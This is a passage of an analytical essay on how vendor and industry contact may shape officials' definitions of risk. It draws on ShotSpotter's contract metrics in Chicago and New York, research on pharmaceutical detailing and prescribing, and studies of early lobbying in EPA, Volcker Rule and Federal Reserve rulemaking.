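Chicago's officials don't appear to have repeated the 97% figure. They relied on a measure in the city's contract, which required the system to detect 90% of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire above .25 calibre, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chicago alderman argues ShotSpotter ‘fulfills what it’s meant to do’*. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that New York's police had a contract with the same percentage and calibre. SoundThinking advertises a contractual guarantee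 of 90% accuracy, with financial penalties if it falls short.

| Measure | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The company's 97% | Alerts and detections that police did not successfully report as errors | Alerts where officers found nothing and reported nothing |
| The 90% in the contracts | Outdoor gunfire that the system detects | Alerts set off by something other than gunfire |
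| The Inspector General's 9.1% | Alerts where police recorded evidence of a gun crime | Real gunfire that left no evidence |

The shared wording suggests that both cities accepted the company's standard measure. But no published draft shows who proposed it, and Chicago may have got it from another city. Chicago didn't hold a competition in 2018. It piggybacked on a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had signed the year before after an advertised tender, and used it as the basis for its own three-year, $33 million contract.

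This measure gives the company a reason to send alerts even when gunfire is unlikely. Suppose an employee hears a bang that is 30% likely to be gunfire. Dismissing a real gunshot would count against the company's 90%, but the contract imposes no penalty if police make a wasted trip because a car backfired. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, saw this incentive to over-report in New York's contract.

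The measure also let Chicago's officials say that the system was working. In December 2020, eight months before the contract was due to end, the city extended it to August 2023. When the extension was criticized, the office responsible said that the company had met the contract's requirements. CBS News pointed out that none of those requirements concerned whether the system made the city safer. According to The Daily Line's *ShotSpotter, police confirm they don't track false gunshot reports as aldermen pounce*, officials told a council committee that the company had "exceeded" the requirements. The police weren't tracking false alarms, so the city had no figures of its own to compare with the company's.

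Chicago had tried gunshot detection in the early 2000s and later judged it "too expensive and ineffective", according to a 2012 news report that the Inspector General cites. In 2012 the police superintendent, Garry McCarthy, brought in ShotSpotter for parts of four districts and said the technology had improved "dramatically". This is about the closest the record comes to showing a buyer's view before and after contact with a vendor. McCarthy may have been repeating a sales pitch, or the technology may really have improved in nine years. The city apparently published no test that would settle which.

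Officials later used the company's measure against it, arguing during the council's fight over whether to keep the system that it had fallen far below the 90% requirement over the previous year. Reporters for the South Side Weekly and Type Investigations (2024) also found that the system had routinely failed to detect shootings in areas it covered. Mayor Brandon Johnson decided not to renew the contract, and the city shut the system down in 2024. Buyers can therefore use a vendor's own measure to hold it to account, but only for the failures the measure counts. This one did not count false alarms, so the company could have sent any number of them without breaching the requirement.

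New York's auditors met more resistance. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that in one month police confirmed only 122 ShotSpotter alerts, or 13%, as shootings, and that officers spent almost 427 hours on the rest. The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of the system, arguing that ShotSpotter gets officers to the scene faster, helps victims and gives a more precise location than an emergency call. It also turned down three of the Comptroller's five recommendations and said that evaluating the system before the next renewal was "not feasible".

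The police department's reasons closely resemble the company's case for its product, so the department may have adopted the company's framing. But police forces cared about arriving quickly long before they could buy gunshot detectors, and a department that has used a system for years may defend it mainly to avoid admitting a mistake. The three tests described earlier don't settle the question. The company probably used the share of shootings detected as a measure before the cities did, and Chicago had no independent evidence for that measure when it extended its contract. We don't know whether either city would have chosen it without the company, though it is an obvious way to judge a gunshot detector.

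The argument over measures continued after Chicago's contract ended. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the mayor hailed a study of the city after the shutdown as proof that the decision had been right. The study's author, Robert Vargas, told a council committee that it was never meant to "establish definitive causation". Public officials can evidently be as selective about figures as vendors are. SoundThinking, for its part, complained that Vargas had measured response times for all emergency calls instead of only those about gunfire.

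### Vendors' wording in public documents

Records of vendors drafting a buyer's policy are rare, and the best example found so far also comes from Chicago. As the mayor moved to end the contract, some council members proposed an ordinance that would let them keep ShotSpotter in their wards. According to South Side Weekly, the Chicago Reader reported that a ShotSpotter lobbyist had helped write it. To support their case, the members asked the police for data, and the police reported that officers responded faster to ShotSpotter alerts than to emergency calls. Eight university professors who reviewed the police report found that it lacked important statistics, and several questioned its response times.

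Contracts are easier to collect than drafts, and they show how little room buyers give to some risks. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Either side can write the boilerplate. All seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had written their own standard terms for IT purchases to protect themselves. Counting clauses can show that a contract leaves out fairness, but not whether the vendor removed it or nobody thought to include it.

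The ShotSpotter ordinance is clearer on that point because there is a report of who helped write it. But that doesn't show that the company changed anyone's mind. The council members already wanted to keep the system when they proposed the ordinance, so the lobbyist may have just given them wording for that view.

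## Do briefings by interested companies change professional judgement where this has been measured?

The closest measured comparison comes from medicine, where researchers have studied for decades how doctors' choices relate to their contact with drug companies. Sales visits to doctors resemble vendors' meetings with public buyers. A sales representative who knows the product better than the doctor describes it in person. The doctor then chooses a medicine that a patient takes and an insurer or health service often pays for, much as an official chooses a chatbot that residents use and taxpayers pay for. Medicine also has better records. Insurers hold data on millions of prescriptions, and according to NEJM Journal Watch, US law has required drug companies since 2013 to make public any payment or gift to a doctor worth more than $10.

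### Sales visits and prescriptions

Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues (2010), in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*, reviewed 58 studies of how information from drug companies relates to prescribing. Of these, 29 looked at sales visits and how often doctors prescribed the promoted drug. Seventeen consistently linked visits to more prescribing, six found more prescribing on some measures and no link on others, five found no link, and one ran no statistical test. None found that visits were linked to less prescribing.

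The size of the link varied widely. In a study of about 74,000 American doctors, one visit brought in 1.6 new prescriptions for one drug, while for another it took six or seven visits to gain one. Personal contact seemed to matter more than advertising. Doctors who met representatives or went to company meetings had 2.3 times the odds of prescribing the promoted drug. The figure for advertisements, mailings and other passive exposure was 1.2, which is compatible with no effect. This fits Kwak's point about relationships, as does the review *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, which describes the personal relationship with the representative as the main driver of doctors' intention to prescribe.

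More prescriptions don't necessarily mean worse judgement, because the promoted drug may be the better one. Ten of the studies therefore measured the quality of prescribing, for example by asking expert panels or checking prescriptions against guidelines. All but one found either that quality was lower among doctors with more company contact or that there was no link.

One small study suggests that the same briefing can both improve and distort judgement. Some trainee doctors heard a talk on Lyme disease by an academic who was also a drug company executive. Researchers then asked 22 trainees who had attended and 53 who hadn't how they would treat the disease. For mild disease, none of the attendees chose a suitable oral antibiotic, compared with 21% of the others. When the disease had affected the heart, the company's drug was an appropriate choice, and attendees had nearly eight times the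 odds of choosing it. They seem to have learned when the drug was needed, but also to have come to see it as needed when it wasn't. The trainees were not assigned to the talk at random, so the two groups may have differed beforehand.

For nearly all the evidence in the review, the link could run in either direction, because doctors who prescribe a lot may attract more visits. Only two of the 58 studies were randomised trials, and neither tested ordinary selling. In the British trial, a health authority instructed a company's representatives to recommend a cheaper stomach drug. In the Canadian trial, a university trained representatives to give evidence-based advice on antibiotics for ear infections. Neither trial detected a change in prescribing.

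Companies' warnings didn't have much measurable effect either. When a regulator made the manufacturer of the painkiller propoxyphene warn doctors about its risks, use kept falling at about the same rate as before, 8% a year. Letters about the risk of seizures from another painkiller, tramadol, also made no detectable difference, though that study counted only nine prescriptions to high-risk patients before the letters and seven after. Doctors may respond more to a company's sales pitch than to its warnings, but the evidence is too limited to be sure. By contrast, the American city changed its drone policy after the vendor described the technology's weak points.

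Spurling and colleagues could not say definitively whether company information makes prescribing better or worse, but they advised doctors to avoid it until somebody shows a net benefit. That policy puts the burden of proof on the companies. It is reasonable for doctors who have other sources of information, but would be harder to follow for a city that has none.

### What happened when hospitals restricted visits

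Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals limited drug-company sales visits ("detailing"). A JAMA study by Larkin and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2017), compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals, in five states, with 24,593 similar doctors whose workplaces had no such policy. The data covered more than 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drugs, including antidepressants and sleeping pills.

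The researchers measured how each drug's share of its class changed at the restricted hospitals, then subtracted the change among the comparison doctors over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new national guideline. Before the policies, a promoted drug had an average share of 19.3%. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, about a twelfth of that share. Drugs that companies weren't promoting gained 0.84 points, from an average of 14.2%.

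The changes were statistically significant in six of the eight classes but at only nine of the 19 hospitals. Significant changes occurred at eight of the 11 hospitals that had restricted both gifts and access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight hospitals.

This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of doctors who see representatives with doctors who don't. But the hospitals chose their own policies, and a hospital that restricts sales visits may also be urging its doctors to save money in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of the briefings from that of the gifts that came with them. It measures what happens when contact stops, so it could understate the original influence if doctors kept habits they had formed earlier.

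An editorial published with the study warned that restricting visits without replacing the education they provide about new drugs could carry risks. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, supports part of this concern. It found that new medicines spread less and more slowly where rules limited companies' access or marketing. Slower uptake can harm or protect patients, depending on whether the new drug turns out to be better or worse than existing ones. Some health systems try to replace this education with independent briefings, which *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* traces to the one-to-one format used by sales representatives.

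### Payments and painkillers

Drug and device companies paid American medical professionals and teaching hospitals a record $14.67 billion in 2025, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* Most of it was for research, but $3.92 billion was for things like consulting, speaking fees and meals. The American Medical Association stresses such payments don't necessarily imply undue influence.

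The broadest review, by Mitchell and colleagues, covered 36 studies. In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to doctors with more prescribing of the paying company's drugs, and the other six had mixed results (Physician's Weekly, 2020). The reviewers thought the link was probably causal because of its timing and because larger payments went with more prescribing, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020). The size of the payments is weaker evidence than it seems, since a company might pay more to doctors who already favour its drug.

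A newer review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026), covers only painkillers. It includes ten American studies with 44 comparisons. In 38, doctors with payments or other company contact had higher prescribing or costs. In the other six, restrictions on marketing were associated with less prescribing. All 44 therefore point the same way, though this count doesn't measure the size of the differences. Two studies could be combined for spending, giving a difference of about $4,785 per doctor per year, with a plausible range of $2,162 to $7,408.

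Gharbia and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for the amount prescribed and the spending, and low for dose strength. All ten studies were observational, and prescription databases don't record how much pain patients are in. A doctor whose patients are in severe pain will prescribe more painkillers and may also interest the companies more.

### Bank supervisors who say "we"

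Doctors don't supervise the companies that visit them, so studies of officials who do supervise companies are a useful check. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, analysed 254 survey responses from staff at the two Dutch bodies that supervise banks and other financial firms. They asked supervisors how far they identified with the financial sector, using statements such as "when I talk about the financial sector, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'", and how their bosses would rate their work.

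Supervisors who had worked longer in the sector identified with it somewhat more, and those who identified more gave themselves lower ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in identification was associated with a rating 0.17 standard deviations lower, or only about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. This link appeared among supervisors who felt little attachment to their own profession, but not among those who felt a lot.

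This result is fragile. The simple correlation between identification with the sector and performance was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The link emerged only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including attachment to the profession, which tended to accompany both identification with the sector and better ratings. The rating also covered matters such as completing assigned duties, not leniency towards banks, so a supervisor who had fully adopted the banks' view might honestly report doing an excellent job.

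The survey measured past employment, whereas early engagement happens on the job. Veltrop and de Haan write that time spent at the supervisory body made no difference to identification with the sector, but their regression shows a small positive link between the two (0.14). That could mean supervisors grow closer to the industry through contact, or that those who already felt close to it stay longer, and a single survey can't show which.

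### Congressional staff and their constituents

In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior aides to members of the US Congress to estimate what share of their constituents supported five policies (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). The aides' answers were often far from the estimates in large opinion surveys. For example, 91% of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales.

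Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups made larger errors. Aides may seek out groups they already agree with, and their own opinions also affected their estimates, so this doesn't show that the groups caused the errors. Most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, so the study can't show whether business or ideology mattered more.

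The researchers therefore added two experiments. In one, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill, and the researchers varied at random who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

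Random assignment makes this experiment the clearest causal evidence here about officials, but it covers only imagined letters. The groups had 17 to 36 people, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance. Still, the experiment examines whose experience officials take as typical, which matters for AI. A vendor that brings a city fifty messages from satisfied users may affect the city's idea of what residents want, even if none of the messages came from people who lost a benefit.

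The other experiment let aides answer an awkward question without revealing their individual answers. Aides saw a list of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, and reported only how many items applied to them. For half the aides, the list included an extra item, a group that had given money to their member of Congress. These aides reported 3.30 items on average, against 2.84 for the others, which suggests that the extra item applied to about 45% of aides. With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly all. Aides who gained a new perspective may also have become better informed.

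The aides who took part may not be typical either. Only 101 replied, a response rate of 9.6%, although they resembled senior congressional staff as a whole in most of the ways the researchers could check.

### From prescriptions to tenders

A doctor makes many small choices, usually alone, while a city buys a chatbot every few years through a committee, so a similar effect would be much harder to detect in procurement. If contact with vendors changed buyers' choices by 1.67 percentage points, it would change the decision of about one city in the sixty-city experiment described earlier, too few to distinguish from chance. The effect could still matter to residents, because a city may have signed a three-year contract, while a doctor can switch drugs next month.

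Inexperience may make cities easier to influence. Spurling and colleagues found that a link between visits from drug company representatives and prescribing was more likely when doctors had previously prescribed little of the promoted drug. This may be partly because those doctors had more room to increase their prescribing. But a city that has never bought an AI system is in a similar position.

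Committees might protect buyers, because one persuaded member has to convince the rest. The nearest medical evidence comes from hospital formularies, the lists of drugs that hospitals stock. One study compared 40 doctors who had asked their hospital to add a drug with 80 who hadn't, and found that those who had asked had 3.4 times the odds of having met the company's representatives. A study of 371 hospital doctors found no significant link between representatives' visits and additions to the formulary. Companies can therefore plausibly get an item onto a committee's agenda through one member, but the evidence doesn't show that they can get it approved.

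Drug companies' payments to doctors are a poorer comparison than their visits, since officials generally face stricter limits on accepting gifts than doctors do. But a free pilot is rather like a free drug sample, and *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a 2017 review, linked both samples and gifts to poorer and costlier prescribing. Hearing from rival companies may not cancel the influence. According to *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, even cancer doctors who take money from all the competing manufacturers may prescribe differently from those who take none, though the evidence is preliminary.

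Doctors also have independent evidence that AI buyers mostly lack. Regulators review a drug's trials before it goes on sale, and published guidelines tell doctors when to use it. Researchers could therefore judge whether the trainees' choices for Lyme disease were right. A city has no equivalent guideline for how many wrong answers about housing benefit are acceptable, so it probably depends more on vendors than a doctor does on sales representatives. Researchers would also find it harder to show that the vendors had misled the city.

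The biggest gap in these studies is that participants were never asked to define a risk. Much of the research on payments concerns switching between equivalent drugs, as *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* points out, and a doctor can change brands without changing any opinion about side effects. In procurement, vendors can influence how a buyer judges risk without making a sale. A city could reject every vendor it met, buy from a company it had never spoken to, and still use average accuracy as its only measure because the first three vendors had recommended it. A study that tracked only purchases, as the medical studies track prescriptions, would find no influence.

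## Does contact before a proposal change what regulators write?

Regulators are a closer comparison than doctors because they produce text. A rule defines what it covers, how to measure that, who must act and what they must do, and a framing of risk consists of much the same choices. American agencies have to publish a proposed rule before the final one, and some have kept records of whom they talked to before the proposal. Researchers have used such records, along with interviews, to study rules on factory emissions, banking and transport, none of which concerned AI.

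### Why a proposal is nearly final

Court decisions have pushed most of the work on a rule to before the proposal is published, although the written comment period is formally when outsiders get to improve it. If a final rule departs too far from the proposal, a court can throw it out because nobody had a chance to comment on the new parts, and the agency may have to start again with a second proposal. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) explains that agencies therefore try to have a rule in essentially final form before they publish the proposal. The courts meant to protect the public's right to comment, but as a result the public can change less of the rule by the time it is asked for comments.

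Officials also need facts that only companies have. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Coglianese that the agency brings companies in early because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Industry lawyers advise their clients to get involved before the proposal, when the people writing the rule most want reliable technical information. Agencies generally don't have to record these early contacts, because the duty to log private conversations begins when they publish the proposal.

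Libgober adds a reason unrelated to courts. Staff who have spent months on one design can't easily switch to another, even if they come to think it is better. For example, in 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to make sure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. Its staff could have written standards for judging whether fees in the whole market were fair, or decided which bank costs were legitimate and let the card networks set the rates. Merchants and consumer groups wanted a price ceiling as close to zero as possible.

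By the time the detailed arguments for these options arrived, Federal Reserve staff had already surveyed 131 banks about their costs. They proposed a ceiling of 12 cents per transaction, the median cost in the survey. Several of the Fed's governors were uneasy, and one asked why the proposal put them "in the price-setting business". The proposal drew some 11,000 comments, Congress held hearings, and a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate. Some of the best-connected companies in the country secured a higher ceiling, but the final rule kept the same design. The new ceiling was about 21 cents, the cost at the 80th percentile of the same survey.

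Companies met with the same staff members who chose the design. The division head in charge of the rule, a senior lawyer, and a senior economist each attended more than half of the early meetings with outsiders. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair, attended one.

The log of one of these meetings comes close to showing that a company proposed a measure. On 5 August 2010, Visa's representatives presented the company's own study of what debit card programmes cost banks and explained how Visa had collected comparable figures. The staff began their survey of bank costs the next month. They may have got the idea from Visa, but an agency told to make fees reasonable would probably have looked at costs anyway, and Visa had little to gain from a price ceiling. Costs became the measure early and remained so, but the log doesn't establish who suggested them.

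### Who regulators heard from

Wagner and colleagues made the most thorough count of early contacts, covering 90 EPA rules issued between 1994 and 2009 that limit toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building. EPA had recorded many early contacts although it didn't have to, and law students used the index of each rule's file to classify every letter, call and meeting by date and sender.

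EPA worked on a typical rule for about four years before proposing it. In that time it averaged 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Formal requests for information led to another 86 exchanges with industry per rule.

Industry had far more informal contacts than public interest groups, but summaries of the study give different ratios because the article's own figures conflict. The text says industry had "at least 170 times" as many, but dividing industry's 84 by the public interest groups' 0.7 gives 120. Rounding can't explain the gap, because any figure that rounds to 0.7 gives a ratio between about 110 and 130. The 84 informal and 86 formal contacts add up to 170, so someone may have mistaken a total for a ratio.

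The number of contacts doesn't measure influence, however. A company might write ten letters to clear up one emissions figure, and Wagner and colleagues note that EPA itself started more than a third of the informal correspondence with industry. Environmental groups also put pressure on EPA, probably bringing nearly all of the lawsuits that led to court-ordered deadlines for about 73% of the rules. Wagner and colleagues suggest that these deadlines may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends even more on the companies that already have the data.

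The larger problem is that nobody knows what EPA would have written without these contacts. Companies seem to have become involved before a first draft existed, so there was no earlier version to compare with the proposal. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this. They also consider whether EPA made its drafts extra strict so that it could relax them later, but they doubt it because judges assess each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry.

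Some indirect evidence suggests that the rules leaned towards industry. Courts ruled on challenges to six of them, and environmental groups won five of those cases. EPA had, for instance, repeatedly refused to limit certain pollutants when most of the industry hadn't yet found ways to control them. This framing favors companies because it limits what the law can require to what they already do. But EPA's lawyers could have arrived at it without industry's help, and environmental groups presumably sued over the rules they thought they could overturn.

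### Meetings and letters on the Volcker Rule

After the financial crisis, banking regulators gave researchers a better view of early meetings. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investment in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left the details to five agencies. Four of them and the Treasury published logs of their meetings. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) analyses the logs for the 15 months between the signing of the law and the proposed rule.

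Banks and other financial firms had 351 meetings, their law firms 35, and their trade associations and advisers 32. Industry had 418 of the 449 meetings, or 93.1%. Public interest, labour and research groups had 19. The other 12 involved Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chair for whom the rule is named, the two senators who sponsored it, or their staffs. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings, almost as many as the 31 for everyone outside the industry. These are probably counts of appearances rather than separate meetings, because the law firms usually came with clients whom Krawiec also counted.

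People sometimes confuse this share with figures for letters from a separate exercise. In autumn 2010, a new council of financial regulators asked for public comments on the rule and received about 8,000 letters. Three of Krawiec's percentages are nearly the same but measure very different things.

| What Krawiec counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the financial industry and its lawyers | 418 of 449 | 93.1% |
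| Letters based on one form letter that urged strict enforcement | 7,316 of about 8,000 | 91% |
| Letters from private individuals, after removing identical copies and duplicates | 1,281 of 1,374 | 93% |

Ordinary citizens sent most of the letters, but the agencies met mainly with industry. It is unclear whether the citizens' letters helped the agencies. Excluding the form letter, they averaged 86 words, and the shortest was just the word "regulate". Many were furious with the banks. By comparison, the securities industry's main trade association sent 19,500 words.

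The difference mattered because the rule depended on definitions. Banks may still buy and sell securities to serve their customers, and from the outside these trades can look just like trades for the bank's own profit. Often they differ mainly in the trader's motive, so whoever decides how to recognise a motive largely decides what the rule forbids. Krawiec found that citizens supported the rule but offered almost nothing on how to recognise motive, whereas the industry's letters contained many detailed legal arguments about it.

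Hedge funds also asked for a narrow reading, because they worried about losing banks' investments in their funds. They compete with banks' own trading desks and could have welcomed tight limits on them. Large investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part. Rivalry between companies didn't bring the opposing view to the regulators, which resembles the silence of AI vendors about a flaw they all share. Krawiec doesn't claim that the meetings changed the proposal, and leaves that question for later work.

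### Did private contact help people get their way?

To tell whether early contact changes a proposal, a researcher needs a record of what the agency had in mind at the start. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, used the "advance notice", a document that some agencies publish before they write a proposal to outline what they are considering and ask for comments. The study covered 19 rules that began with an advance notice, from seven transport-related agencies, on subjects such as bridge inspections and school bus safety.

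Coders compared each advance notice with the proposal that followed, or with the notice announcing that the agency had dropped the idea, and recorded whether the agency had moved towards more regulation, less or neither. They then read a sample of comments on the advance notice and recorded which way each commenter wanted the agency to move. If the agency moved that way, the commenter counted as having got the desired shift. Yackee's team also telephoned the commenters and asked whether they had been in touch with officials privately.

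Of the 126 people who answered that question, 49 had had private contact. After adjusting for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the proposal, Yackee estimated that private contact raised commenters' chance of getting the shift they wanted from 58% to 82%. The result held after also adjusting for other tactics, such as going through a member of Congress, and for the commenters' age, education and politics.

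Those who had private contact were also 52% more likely to have given the agency data or scientific studies, and 62% more likely to have offered wording for the rule. They may therefore have succeeded by informing officials, by saving them work or by persuading them. Officials may have preferred to talk to people they already agreed with, in which case the contact didn't cause the success. The advance notice is also an imperfect starting point, because companies could have met the agency before it came out.

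Businesses were less prominent in Yackee's study than in the other two. They made up only 31% of those with private contacts, while government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made up 39% and everyone else the rest. Businesses also gave their own contacts the lowest ratings for influence. Their smaller share may be partly because Yackee counted each person once, however often they telephoned an agency, whereas Wagner and colleagues counted every call. States also build and run much of the transport system, so they have a lot of the technical knowledge that only companies have in other fields.

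### Rules that never appeared

The agencies withdrew seven of Yackee's 19 rules before finishing them. A researcher who collects only published rules would miss this form of influence. Private contact seemed to matter more for the withdrawn rules, where it was associated with a 41-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting the desired shift, compared with 18 points for the 12 rules that agencies completed.

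Yackee's two footnotes giving the underlying probabilities are almost certainly swapped. They attach the rise from 64% to 82% to the withdrawn rules and the rise from 43% to 84% to the completed ones, the reverse of the main text. The regression results match the main text. For completed rules, the estimated coefficient is 0.958, which means that contact multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6, and going from 64% to 82% also multiplies the odds by about 2.6.

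As Yackee warns, neither number deserves much weight. The estimate for withdrawn rules comes from 41 people, but people who commented on the same rule share the same outcome, so there are in effect only seven cases. Business also didn't do most of the blocking. Of the 20 people with private contacts on withdrawn rules, ten were from government and four from business, and it isn't regulatory capture when, say, a state transport department talks an agency out of a bad idea.

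For AI, missing withdrawn rules would leave a serious gap in the evidence. For example, an agency might consider requiring companies to keep records of chatbot conversations, hear from several vendors that this is impractical, and drop the plan. Unless the agency had published an advance notice, researchers would have no text in which to look for the vendors' framing.

### What investors thought the meetings were worth

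Libgober used stock prices to look for the effects of lobbying. If a new rule treats a company better than investors had expected, the company's share price should rise soon after the rule appears. The Federal Reserve had begun publishing logs of its staff's meetings under Dodd–Frank, so Libgober could see which listed companies had met the staff before each proposal. Time stamps from the Federal Reserve's website showed when news of 52 proposals and 37 final rules came out.

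Share prices move all the time, and some move much more than others, so Libgober divided each price change by the change one would normally expect over the same period:

standardised return = price change ÷ (usual volatility per minute × √minutes)

Suppose a share's usual volatility is 5 cents per minute. Random movements partly cancel out, so the expected movement over 36 minutes is only 6 times as large, or 30 cents. A rise of 15 cents in that time would count as 0.5.

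Half an hour after a proposal came out, shares in companies that had met the regulator's staff were on average half a standard deviation higher than expected by chance. Libgober estimates the gain at over $4 billion by then and over $10 billion after three hours.

A good proposal could benefit the whole industry, so Libgober compared each company that had met the staff with its most similar competitor that hadn't. He matched them on market value, political spending, number of lawyers among directors and senior managers, and number of analysts following the company. The competitors also gained, but less, and the difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion to the companies that had met the staff. Companies that had submitted written comments did no better when a final rule came out than their closest competitors that hadn't.

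Two checks make it less likely that the pattern is an accident. Libgober repeated the analysis at randomly chosen times and found no unusual gains. Libgober also found that companies that sometimes lobby did about as well as the passive companies when the Federal Reserve announced rules they hadn't lobbied on, so the gains don't simply reflect investors liking companies that lobby.

The announcements almost certainly moved the prices, but Libgober calls the idea that companies gained more because they had met the staff "more speculative, although plausible". Investors may have feared the worst for the companies most exposed to a rule, and those companies would also have had the most reason to ask for a meeting. The competitors that stayed away had their own reasons for doing so, which may also have affected their share prices. The comparison could also understate what the lobbying achieved.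 If PayPal persuades the Federal Reserve to exempt its kind of payment service, a rival with the same kind of service benefits without lobbying.

Share prices also don't show whether regulators learned from a company or adopted its framing. Investors would welcome PayPal's exemption whether the staff had learned something true about how PayPal works or had accepted a misleading account of it. So even if the meetings caused the gains, the result would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

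### Whose terms end up in the draft

None of these four studies compared how officials described a problem with how a company had described it to them. The degree of match, which political scientists call "frame congruence", would be a more direct measure here than meetings or share prices, but a close match wouldn't show where the officials' framing came from.

The best evidence on wording comes from people who have supplied draft text to regulators. One corporate official told Coglianese that the company spent nine months turning its own design and operating practices into a complete regulation, with an explanatory introduction and technical data. The company gave EPA the 300-page document before the agency had properly started, and the official said that it had "a tremendous impact". A lawyer interviewed for a guide to EPA rulemaking recommended supplying draft language because whatever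 the agency leaves in "reflects your thinking and has your perspective".

If a company's current practice becomes the text of a rule, the rule will tend to cover risks the company already guards against. That may be fine if the company is unusually careful. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success, and neither account includes the agency's side. But the method they describe, writing the first version and letting officials edit it, makes a framing easiest to trace, because a researcher could compare the 300 pages with the proposal to see what officials kept.

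Wagner and colleagues suggest why an early framing might last. By the time a proposal comes out, companies have already made their biggest requests in private, so their formal comments tend to ask for small adjustments. Public interest groups are more likely to be seeing the draft for the first time and to object to its basic approach. Accepting such an objection could force the agency to publish a second proposal, so officials may find it quicker to refuse and risk a lawsuit. Wagner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that EPA rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stronger one.

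Agencies can also remove a requirement from a proposal more easily than they can add one, because people have already had a chance to comment on the text being removed. Suppose an agency proposes that companies test the accuracy of their chatbots and publish the results. A vendor who opposes publication is asking the agency to delete a few lines, while a residents' group that wants a right to appeal against wrong answers is asking for a new duty that nobody else has had a chance to discuss. If the early meetings didn't cover appeals, it may be hard to add them during the comment period.

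### Business often loses in public

There is good evidence that companies don't always get what they want from regulators. The banks failed to stop the ceiling on debit card fees despite their allies in Congress. Libgober read 215 comment letters from listed companies on the Federal Reserve's rules and checked how far the Fed met the first three requests in each. It met all three in full for only 11 letters (5%), and for about a quarter it met none, even in part. The typical letter had one request met in full and another met with major changes.

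Older studies reviewed by Wagner and colleagues had mixed results. Golden studied eight federal rules and found that agencies mostly resisted major changes and tended to side with commenters who supported the proposal. Yackee and Yackee studied 40 less prominent rules at four agencies and found that the changes favoured business. The air pollution rules fit the second finding. EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule after the comment period, and 83% of them weakened the rule in some way.

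That last figure is less reliable than it looks. The coders couldn't see who had asked for each change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry wanted the weaker version and public interest groups the stronger one. Two coders reading the same material often disagreed about some categories. The coding also treats a new exemption for a whole class of factories the same as slightly more flexibility in meeting a limit.

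These results may be compatible. Companies often lose the large arguments in public and win many of the small ones, as one would expect if agencies had settled the large questions earlier. But this pattern doesn't show that companies settled them. An agency that had adopted an industry's framing in private would reject most requests for major change, and so would an independent agency that was confident in its own work. In the debit card case, the staff kept a design that the banks hated.

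A city buying a chatbot has less protection than these agencies do. It usually doesn't publish a draft tender for residents to comment on, so if its early meetings with vendors leave something out, the next people to read the tender will probably be vendors. Agencies that consult on AI rules at least publish the comments they receive, so anyone can compare what companies asked for with what the agency wrote.

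## Have consultations on AI policy taken over the industry's definition of risk?

Governments have asked for views on AI so often in recent years that researchers can study thousands of written comments. In a few cases, leaks also let them compare a company's private requests with what officials later published. The comments give little sign that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. The leaked papers and successive drafts show that officials ended up close to vendors on some questions, especially who is responsible for harm, and moved away from them on others. None of these records proves that contact with vendors caused these outcomes.

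### What businesses put in writing

Tran and colleagues collected comments from 40 American dockets, the public files in which agencies gather responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 concerned AI and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They removed form letters, near-copies and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. A language model then picked out the sources each comment cited. On documents the researchers had marked by hand, it found more than 80% of the citations, and about 80% of those it marked were correct.

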